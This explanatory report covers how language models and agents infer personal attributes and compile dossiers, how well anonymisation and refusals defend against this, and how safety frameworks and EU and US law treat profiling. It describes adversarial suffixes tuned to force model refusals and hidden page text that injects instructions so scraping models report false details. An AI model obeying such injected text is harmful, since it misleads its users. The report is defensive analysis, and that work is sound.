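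After reading their dossiers, 27% of the volunteers thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues have not released their agent, and they want AI companies to test models for this ability before releasing them.

Their main concern is the price of doing this to many people at once. Dossiers on 10,000 employees or political activists would cost about $1 million at $100 each, compared with about $22 million for 30 hours of an investigator's time per person. The lower figure excludes checking, so an employer who wanted to be sure of each claim before acting on it would have to pay people to verify it and would save less. A scammer who can tolerate errors, or a government that doesn't care whom it wrongly suspects, would save the full amount.

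Someone who knows an agent may investigate them could try to mislead it. Paleka and colleagues tested this with one volunteer by planting false information online that they could later remove. According to 爱范儿, the decoys included a thank-you to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with other sources and noted in its dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring some details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more on checking.

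The decoys did poorly, but they were only a few small changes to a long and mostly truthful record. An agent can easily spot a false birth year if several older pages give the real one. The test doesn't show how well decoys would work if someone had supplied false details from the start, or if few true ones were online.

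## How well anonymisation, rewriting and refusals prevent inference

The usual defence against inference is to remove true personal details, and few people plant false ones. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of agents that re-identify people from anonymised text, describes redacting explicit identifiers as standard practice for releasing large text datasets. Software finds and masks names, places, dates and numbers. It might turn the forum post about trams into "[NUMBER] night shift [DATE], then straight to the school run. At least the trams are back." The clues to the writer's night work, child and town all remain, because none of them is a name or a place.

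### Why masking falls short

Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their 2023 study through a commercial Microsoft tool that masked locations, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The effect of masking across the five attributes the tool covers depended on how hard the inference was.

| Hardness | Accuracy, original comments | Accuracy, masked comments |
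|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking worked best on attributes that people had more or less stated. It also helped at level 4, where the clue is often an obscure name that the masking tool can find. The drop at level 5 amounts to a single label.

Developers have often measured anonymisation by the share of identifying words that a tool masks, which can be misleading. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. A tool that masks only the writer's current age has removed half the clues, but anyone who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 can still work it out.

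The SPIA benchmark, from *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, instead measures what an attacker can still infer about everyone in a document:

$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the number of attributes that the original text reveals about person $i$, and $A_i$ is the number that an attacker can still infer after anonymisation. If a text reveals ten attributes of an applicant and two of a witness, and the attacker can still infer four of the applicant's and both of the witness's, protection is 1 − 6/12 = 50%.

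The SPIA paper used 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to test a model trained to find identifying words. The model masked 94% of those words, but the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could still infer about two thirds of the attributes (33% protection).

The score gives a person's sex the same weight as their name, so a judgment that hides an applicant's name but calls her "she" loses a point. The result therefore doesn't mean that the attacker could name two thirds of the people, but it does show that counting masked words is a poor way to measure what an attacker can infer. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise argues for judging anonymisation by whether an attacker can re-identify people.

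### Rewriting until the guess fails

Staab and colleagues' 2024 paper introduced adversarial anonymisation, which uses the attack to guide the defence. One language model infers attributes from the text, and another rewrites the passages that gave them away. If $t_i$ is the text after $i$ rounds and $A_i$ is the set of attributes that the first model can infer from it, then

$$A_i = M_{\text{inf}}(t_i), \qquad t_{i+1} = M_{\text{anon}}(t_i, A_i)$$

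The loop stops when $A_i$ is empty or after a fixed number of rounds. On the forum post, it might go like this:

| Round | Text | What the first model infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third night shift this week, then straight to the school run. At least the trams are back. | Works nights, looks after a child, lives in a town with trams |
| 1 | Third night shift this week, then straight to the school run. At least getting home is easier again. | Works nights, looks after a child |
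| 2 | Long week at work, and more to do at home. At least getting home is easier again. | Nothing specific |

The final version reveals little, but it would no longer attract sympathy or advice from other parents who work nights, which may have been the point of posting.

The researchers tested the loop on 426 of their Reddit profiles. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text, 66.3% after commercial masking, 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without the attacker's feedback, the final accuracy of the guesses was about ten percentage points higher.

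The loop was much better at hiding cities than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of country-level locations right, but only 1.3% of city-level ones. After commercial masking, it got 24.6% of city-level locations right. Hiding the city helps protect against re-identification, because knowing someone's city narrows the search far more than knowing their country.

Fifty people also rated anonymised versions of synthetic posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop's rewrites scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the masked versions. The rewrites' score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so the extra protection came with some loss of meaning.

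Even after perfect rewriting, an attacker can guess the most common value of an attribute and be right as often as that value occurs. For an attribute with two equally common values, 50% accuracy can therefore mean complete protection. A post's topic can also reveal an attribute. In some cases the rewriting loop removed every mention of a writer's sex, but GPT-4 still guessed it correctly because the post was about shades of lipstick, and hiding the topic as well would have left nothing to post.

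These results also favour the defence because GPT-4 was the attacker both inside the loop and in the final test. The SPIA paper tested the loop with several rewriting models against Claude Sonnet 4.5. It protected 76% to 87% of the attributes in short synthetic posts, but only 31% to 51% in court judgments.

They attribute part of this weakness to the loop's focus on one person, when the judgments mention four people on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, 47% of the applicants' attributes were safe, compared with 36% for everyone in the judgments. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for five of the six rewriting models, telling the model to find and redact personal information protected even the applicant better than the loop did. With GPT-4.1, redaction kept 64% of the applicants' attributes safe and the loop kept 45% safe, though the redacted text was less useful.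 The judgments are also about 15 times as long as the posts, so a few rounds of rewriting may miss too many clues.

A user who runs the loop on a company's model must first send that company the original text. Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, came close to GPT-4 in the 2024 tests, but it is too large for most home computers. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *GRASP* (2026) therefore train a single small model to infer attributes, rewrite the text and judge whether it is still useful. The training examples come from runs of the loop in which a later rewrite was both more private and more useful than the one before.

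### Newer defences and the attackers they assume

The method in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* is meant to keep the details the writer needs. A language model identifies the purpose of a text, lists the clues to each personal attribute and limits how much the text may reveal about that attribute. It then rewrites mainly the clues that don't serve the purpose. If the writer of the forum post wants tips from other parents on night shifts, the model keeps the references to the shifts and the school run but removes the reference to trams.

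*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two techniques. The first improves the loop of attack and rewriting by showing the rewriting model which words the attacker relied on and how it reasoned from them. The second appends a string of text that makes a language model refuse to answer questions about the post's writer. Software finds this string by replacing parts of it at random and keeping the changes that make a refusal more likely.

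| Defence | Attacker it assumes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop, five rounds | GPT-4, reading only the rewritten posts | 87% | 42% |
| Intent-based rewriting, two datasets | A language model reading only the rewritten posts | 65% and 61% | 35% and 41% |
| Improved loop | GPT-4o, reading only the rewritten posts | 71% | 27–41% |
| Improved loop and suffix | An open model that the defender can also run | 41–57% | 0–4.5% |

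The studies used different texts and attackers, so the last column is not a ranking. Comparisons within each study are fairer. The intent-based researchers ran the original loop on their own data and got 37% and 33%, so their method was about as private on one dataset and clearly less private on the other. However, it keeps more of the meaning, scoring 0.96 and 0.98 against the loop's 0.83 and 0.85.

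They also report improving the overall balance between privacy and usefulness by about 30%. This figure is harder to interpret because two of the five parts of their usefulness score count words shared with the original text, which rewards tools that change little. On the first dataset, commercial masking scored 0.83 for usefulness and the original loop 0.79, even though the masked text was barely readable.

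Against GPT and Gemini models, the improved loop in *Stop Tracking Me!* performed between one percentage point worse and eleven points better than the original loop. The suffix produced the most dramatic results, but it also relies on the most generous assumptions. Tuning it requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, and Yan and colleagues report no suffix results for GPT or Gemini. A suffix tuned on three Llama models did work on two others, also from the Llama family.

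The figures of 0–4.5% also count every refusal as a failed attack. When the researchers assumed that the attacker guesses at random after a refusal, the success rate rose to 13–16%. An attacker could also use a different model, or notice the strange string at the end of the post and delete it.

Hidden instructions can also protect facts that people state openly. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who use language models to collect email addresses, phone numbers and job details from large numbers of personal web pages. In their defence, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, the page's owner adds text that is invisible to human visitors but leads the model to report false details. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text tricks a model into following instructions from someone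 other than its user.

Liu and colleagues found that adding hidden text to a page forces attackers back to older tools. This protects some kinds of information better than others. On the study's synthetic pages, a simple search for text patterns found every email address but scored only 5% on employers and 1% on occupations, compared with 87% and 78% for GPT-4. Someone who wants to hide an email address therefore has to combine the hidden text with an older method, such as showing the address as an image.

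Attempts to get around the hidden text had limited success, but the tests used models from 2024 or earlier. The defence also relies on a security flaw that AI developers want to fix, because criminals can use it to hijack agents. If developers fix the flaw, the protection will disappear without the page's owner noticing.

In all of the rewriting tests, the attacker had only the protected text. *AgentDoxx* points out that earlier evaluations considered only language models working alone, so it is unclear how well the defences work against an attacker with web search. A person who starts to anonymise new posts may also gain little while years of old ones remain online, because long histories tend to reveal the same attribute in several places.

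### What people notice and how they rewrite

Most people don't use anonymisation or rewriting tools, so their privacy depends on whether they notice what a post reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 American adults could do this. Each person read four short texts from SynthPAI, rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes, and then learned which attribute the model could infer.

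The participants rated the right attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. All four attributes were recognised by 8% of participants, compared with about 3% expected from random answers, and 14% missed all four, compared with about 13%.

The participants then tried to rewrite each text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute, and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded at the same task 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from chatbot messages, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. Rescriber's figures count only the texts in which it found something to change. There were only 32 texts, so ChatGPT's score probably represents 16 successes and Rescriber's scores six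 and three.

One text was about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a palace where an executed monarch is said to wander the ornate halls. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented this by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and by dropping the word "ornate". This kept the story but removed the information a reader would need to visit the palace.

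Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 36% |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

These success rates overstate how often rewrites work in general, because the researchers aimed to include equal numbers of successes and failures. The ranking is more informative, although the last two rows are based on very few cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, because it usually changes the wording but keeps the clue. In the intent-based study, automatic paraphrasing lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 65% to 61%.

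People would probably do worse in everyday life, where nobody tells them that a text is risky or which attribute to hide. If noticing a risk and removing it were independent, people would do both only about 13% of the time (0.48 × 0.28). But the participants worked on strangers' texts, and they might take more care over their own secrets.

### Refusals

AI companies could also train their models to refuse to infer personal attributes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from Meta and OpenAI refused no such requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

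More recent models still comply with such requests. Yan and colleagues write that requests for attribute inference look benign and don't trigger refusals, and that most safety guidelines technically permit them, although they cite the 2023 study for the second point. When the SPIA researchers validated their method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred 91% of the attributes correctly, so it can't have refused often. Claude Fable 5.2 named the people who wrote Reddit comments for Desai and colleagues. But these were all research tasks, and models may well refuse more often when a user asks for a stranger's home address or admits to a grudge.

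Refusals are more common for photos, but they vary greatly. *VISTA* (2026) tested six older models with questions about people in photos. Four of them, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusals depended partly on how the person looked. It refused 65% of the time for photos of Asian people and 49% for photos of Middle Eastern people.

Profiling requests are hard to refuse because they often look like ordinary text analysis. A stalker, a historian studying an old letter and a moderator who suspects that a user is a child may all paste in some text and ask about its author. A usage policy can forbid stalking, but the text and question usually don't reveal the user's purpose to the model. The first step of adversarial anonymisation is also attribute inference, so a model that always refused to do it couldn't help people anonymise their text this way.

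Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to analyse someone's writing is malicious, and that a filter correctly classifies 95% of malicious requests and 95% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly refuse 4,995 ordinary ones, or about 53 for each malicious request it stopped. Few companies would accept that rate of wrongful refusals for a task as common as text analysis.

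Providers can also look for patterns across an account's requests, which could catch mass profiling that refusals miss. An account that submits thousands of strangers' posts and asks the same questions about each looks quite different from a historian's account. Monitoring would be less effective against a stalker with a single victim, and it would not stop people who run an open model on their own computers.

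## What dangerous-capability standards say about profiling

Companies can choose whether to look for mass profiling by their users, unless a standard or law requires it. The leading AI developers have published standards for testing new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm. These standards concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all published one, but none of their standards sets a threshold for profiling. European law addresses profiling much more directly, but it mostly regulates what people use profiling for.

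### How a capability standard works

The developer first names a risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then evaluates whether a model has reached the threshold and, if so, adds the safeguards before releasing the model.

OpenAI's Astra is a recent example. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring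 added about 20% computing overhead and that the company was rewriting the standard itself.

Many thresholds measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than without it. The result depends on the baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one could release a long series of small improvements without ever finding much uplift.

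Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, in case a model improves before the next full assessment. But it may decide that a release adds little risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies. At least at Anthropic, these thresholds are less binding than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if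 only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

### Profiling in the company standards

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's main standard, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation.

| Developer | Main risks with thresholds | Manipulation or persuasion | Surveillance or profiling |
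|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Only in a separate compliance framework | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Only in a separate governance framework | No |
| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Yes, as an "exploratory" threshold | No |
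| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion, loss of control | Yes | No |

Anthropic's policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on how AI affects society. Its compliance framework, described on its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026), also covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

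In December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from "low" to "critical", but it dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than most misuse of a profile could cause.

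*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects to the removal of persuasion and to the general approach of defending only against dangers that a company can already describe in detail. OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that influence operations are easier to catch by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release. This argument is reasonable and also applies to mass profiling, except by people who run an open model themselves.

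OpenAI included manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

Google's threshold for manipulation is more specific. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. To study this, Google DeepMind (2026) measured the attitudes of participants, randomly assigned each person to a comparison without AI or to a model steered more or less explicitly, and afterwards measured their attitudes and behaviour. The AI groups differ in how the researchers steered the model, not in what information it had about the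 participant, so comparing the groups can't show how much a personal profile would add to the model's influence.

Meta's framework does not cover manipulation, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* tests for the same three catastrophic risks. The Shanghai framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross. In the laboratory's 2025 tests, most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed any red line.

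A threshold for manipulation covers only some profiling. It would count a system's guess that someone is anxious about money if the system used the guess to change that person's mind, but not a dossier that gives a stalker someone's address, because that harm doesn't depend on persuading anybody.

Companies come closer to forbidding profiling in their usage policies, which are rules for customers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited compiling people's private information without their authorisation, social scoring, and inferring sensitive attributes. Such rules let a company close the accounts of people who break them, but don't require it to measure how well a new model can profile people or to delay the release if the results are alarming.

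### The EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), comes closer to covering profiling than any of the company standards. Providers can follow the Code to show that they meet the extra duties in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

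The Code's clearest reference to profiling comes under harmful manipulation, one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber offence. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A campaign that uses a model to infer each voter's fears and write messages that exploit them fits this definition well.

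Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give privacy and the protection of personal data as an example to consider, alongside about ten others such as discrimination and harm to the environment. Signatories then examine possible sources of each risk, including access to tools, the ability to process data in bulk, and capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. Profiling could qualify as such a capability, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both privacy and personal data.

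A risk found in this way must have three essential characteristics to count as systemic:

1. It is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. This impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the companies that build products on the model.

The first is probably the hardest for profiling to meet, because older and smaller models can already infer many attributes. The Code also lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk but aren't essential. They include whether the risk grows with a model's ability or its number of users, and whether the harm is hard to reverse, as it is when someone's secret becomes public.

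Signatories to the Code have stricter duties if profiling comes under manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, than if it comes only under privacy. For the compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For privacy, a company may conclude that the risk is not systemic and do no further analysis, but it must still describe how it looked for such risks in its report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The Code also calls for good faith and precaution where the evidence is incomplete, which would give a company a sound basis for treating profiling as a systemic risk.

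These rules make manipulation one of four compulsory risks, but OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for the other three and none for manipulation. Its definition of manipulation also omits personalised targeting. The public document is only a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more. But OpenAI describes its whole approach to manipulation as exploratory and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

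The Code applies to models rather than finished products, but signatories must take into account the software that others are likely to build with a model. For profiling, this includes agents with web search.

### European rules on what profiling is for

Other parts of the AI Act apply based on a system's purpose, so they can cover a small, old model as well as the latest one. Two of the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, directly concern profiling.

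The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A welfare office might break the ban, for example, if it delayed someone's benefits because a system had rated them unreliable based on years of their posts.

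The second ban forbids using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a police force could add a minor fact to a personality score and argue that the ban no longer applies.

The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort people individually by inferred race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. This ban doesn't cover the same inferences made from written posts.

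The rules also list high-risk uses that are not banned, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A listed system can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that only puts job applications into a standard format could therefore be exempt, but not if it also infers each applicant's conscientiousness.

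These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties start, people profiled by employers or lenders must rely mainly on older law, especially the GDPR.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, interests, behaviour or location. This clearly includes inferring personal attributes. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers inaccurate systems as well as accurate ones.

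EU law sets stricter rules for data that reveal health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive attributes. The EU's Court of Justice has extended these rules to inferences. In 2022 it held that an official's published declaration of interests could reveal sexual orientation by naming a partner. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. By that reasoning, a retailer's pregnancy score is probably health data too.

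An organisation may process sensitive data only under an exception, such as explicit consent. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, which may include their posts. In 2024 the Court held that a man's public mention of his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for personalised advertising.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face serious decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court decided that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The company that draws the inference can therefore be responsible, even if another company acts on it. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiles based on sensitive data to target advertisements.

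### American bills and state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, follows the capability approach. As Anthropic explains, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which an AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

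Harm from profiling is usually spread over many smaller incidents. A service that enabled frauds costing 100 million people $10 each would do $1 billion in damage, but that would hardly count as a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on catastrophic harm. GovAI notes that the two state laws and the EU's rules built on company frameworks, which may help explain why they share the companies' priorities.

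State privacy laws regulate profiling according to how it is used. California treats the inferences a business draws to build a consumer profile as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers can ask to see them. Colorado, Virginia and several other states let residents opt out of profiling used for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. Since January 2026, Texas has banned government bodies from using AI for some kinds of social scoring.

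The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would have the federal government test advanced AI for dangers including a significant erosion of civil liberties. That scope is broader than the thresholds in the company standards and could cover surveillance. A separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have restricted police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not.

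### Regulating the ability or the use

Take a system that estimates people's conscientiousness from their posts. Under European law, its treatment depends on who uses it and why.

| Use | Main EU rule |
|---|---|
| A psychologist studies volunteers who have consented | GDPR |
| An employer ranks job applicants | GDPR, and high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The police predict who will commit crimes from this score alone | Banned |

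A capability standard would treat all three cases alike, because the system has the same ability in each. That approach suits weapons, where a single misuse can be disastrous, so a regulator has to act before one happens. It suits profiling less well, because safeguards that removed the ability would also prevent its harmless uses, such as anonymising text.

Rules about use work best against organisations that have something to lose. An employer, for example, keeps records and has lawyers who want to avoid fines. The rules offer little protection against an anonymous scammer. They also have gaps. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which may include keeping a private dossier on a neighbour, although stalking laws still apply. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

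Limits on models could help most in these cases, and Paleka and colleagues have asked companies to test for profiling before release. The companies would first have to decide how much profiling is too much. A skilled investigator has always been able to compile a dossier on one person, so a useful threshold would probably concern cost and scale, such as the price at which an agent can produce accurate dossiers on thousands of people.

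## How a profiling system would be classified on the evidence

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that takes a person's name and employer and reports on their family, relationships and home. It performs the same as the agent that Paleka and colleagues tested against professional investigators. No company standard has a threshold for profiling, but a safety team could still assess the agent as it would assess a model that helps with cyberattacks. The team would describe a harm, choose an actor, work out what that actor could do without AI, measure the uplift, allow for safeguards and decide.

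### The harm, the actor and the baseline

The harm has to be specific because the same agent helps some people much more than others. In this example, a government wants to intimidate 100,000 people who signed an online petition and needs to know where they live and who their relatives are.

The government lacks staff. The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer, so profiling 100,000 people would take about 400,000 hours, a year's work for more than 200 full-time investigators. A profiling system would save a stalker with one victim only an afternoon, and would help mainly by supplying skills the stalker lacks.

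Investigators cost $284 per person, which would come to $28.4 million for 100,000 people. The agent reached the same score, 55%, for $16 per person, or $1.6 million in total. Both totals are based on averages from seven volunteers, and the cost per person might change at that scale. The totals also cover only about a dozen questions per person. Full dossiers for 100,000 people, at $100 each, would cost $10 million.

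The investigators are an imperfect baseline because, as Antipov notes, they were free to use AI services, so their results don't show how they would have done without AI. Google's standard compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and the agent's advantage would probably be larger against that baseline. But a government doesn't have to pay $72 an hour. If its own staff cost $10 an hour, each investigation would cost about $39, only two and a half times what the agent costs. A government also already has many of its residents' addresses, so the agent would help it most against critics who live abroad.

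### Accuracy, cost or harm

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing. They recommend testing three groups: people with conventional tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The contest tested only an agent working alone and investigators who could use AI if they liked, so $U$ can't be calculated exactly from its results. Dividing the agent's results by the investigators' gives a rough substitute.

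| Measure | Agent | Investigators | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, $16 budget | 55% | 55% | None |
| Correct answers, $70 budget | 78% | 55% | 1.4 times |
| Cost per person at equal scores | $16 | $284 | 18 times |
| People investigated for $1.6 million | 100,000 | about 5,600 | 18 times |
| Harm done | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. If a company used that ratio as its threshold for profiling, the agent would be far below it on accuracy and far above it on cost. With the larger budget, the agent gave about 5.8 times as many correct answers per dollar as the investigators, which would put it just above the threshold.

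Accuracy is the better measure for the stalker, who can spend more on a single target, while cost matters more to the government. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which covers real misuse of the company's models, judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. The imagined agent's uplift is mostly in scale.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people can't do something at all without AI, as a special warning. According to Antipov, 12% of the volunteers doubted that a professional could have compiled a dossier as detailed as theirs. If they were right, the agent would have a new ability rather than just doing existing work more cheaply. But their doubts don't prove this, since most of the volunteers had presumably never hired an investigator. The 15 questions that only the agent answered don't prove it either, because the investigators stopped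 after four hours.

The link between cost and harm is easiest to see in fraud. A scam that takes $1,000 from each victim has to succeed with 1.6% of its targets to cover investigations at $16 each, and with 28.4% to cover human investigators at $284 per target. Hardly any mass fraud reaches the higher rate, so cheap profiling could make some frauds profitable for the first time. Cruder profiles cost far less. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a study of how profiles could support deception, extracted and inferred profiles of 14 participants for 14 to 18 cents each. At that price, one $1,000 success in about 6,000 attempts would cover the profiling.

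This calculation shows when profiling pays for itself, but it doesn't show that a fraudster with a profile succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same message.

### Safeguards and the decision

A company that runs the agent on its own servers can watch for bulk use. If it closed any account that investigated 200 people, the government would need 500 accounts to investigate 100,000 people. That would add $25,000 to the government's bill if each account cost $50 to set up, an increase of less than 2%. With a limit of five people per account, the government would need 20,000 accounts, which would add $1 million, or about 63%. The company therefore has to set a low limit or make new accounts hard to open. Neither measure would matter if the government could run an equally good open model itself.

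The harm from the agent would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if all 100,000 people lost $1,000 each, the damage would total $100 million.

The EU's Code of Practice is more flexible. Its hardest condition for profiling to meet is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Older models can guess attributes from text, but they may be unable to carry out a long investigation. A company could check this by running the same contest with an older model.

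On this evidence, the company could reasonably release the agent with strict limits on bulk use, but should not sell it to a government like the one in the example. The main uncertainty is how much harm the agent would cause, which the contest didn't measure.

### What a high score leaves open

A high benchmark score cannot settle how a profiling system should be classified. The matching system built by Lermen and colleagues found up to 68% of matches at 90% precision, but the test did not measure how anyone would use the names.

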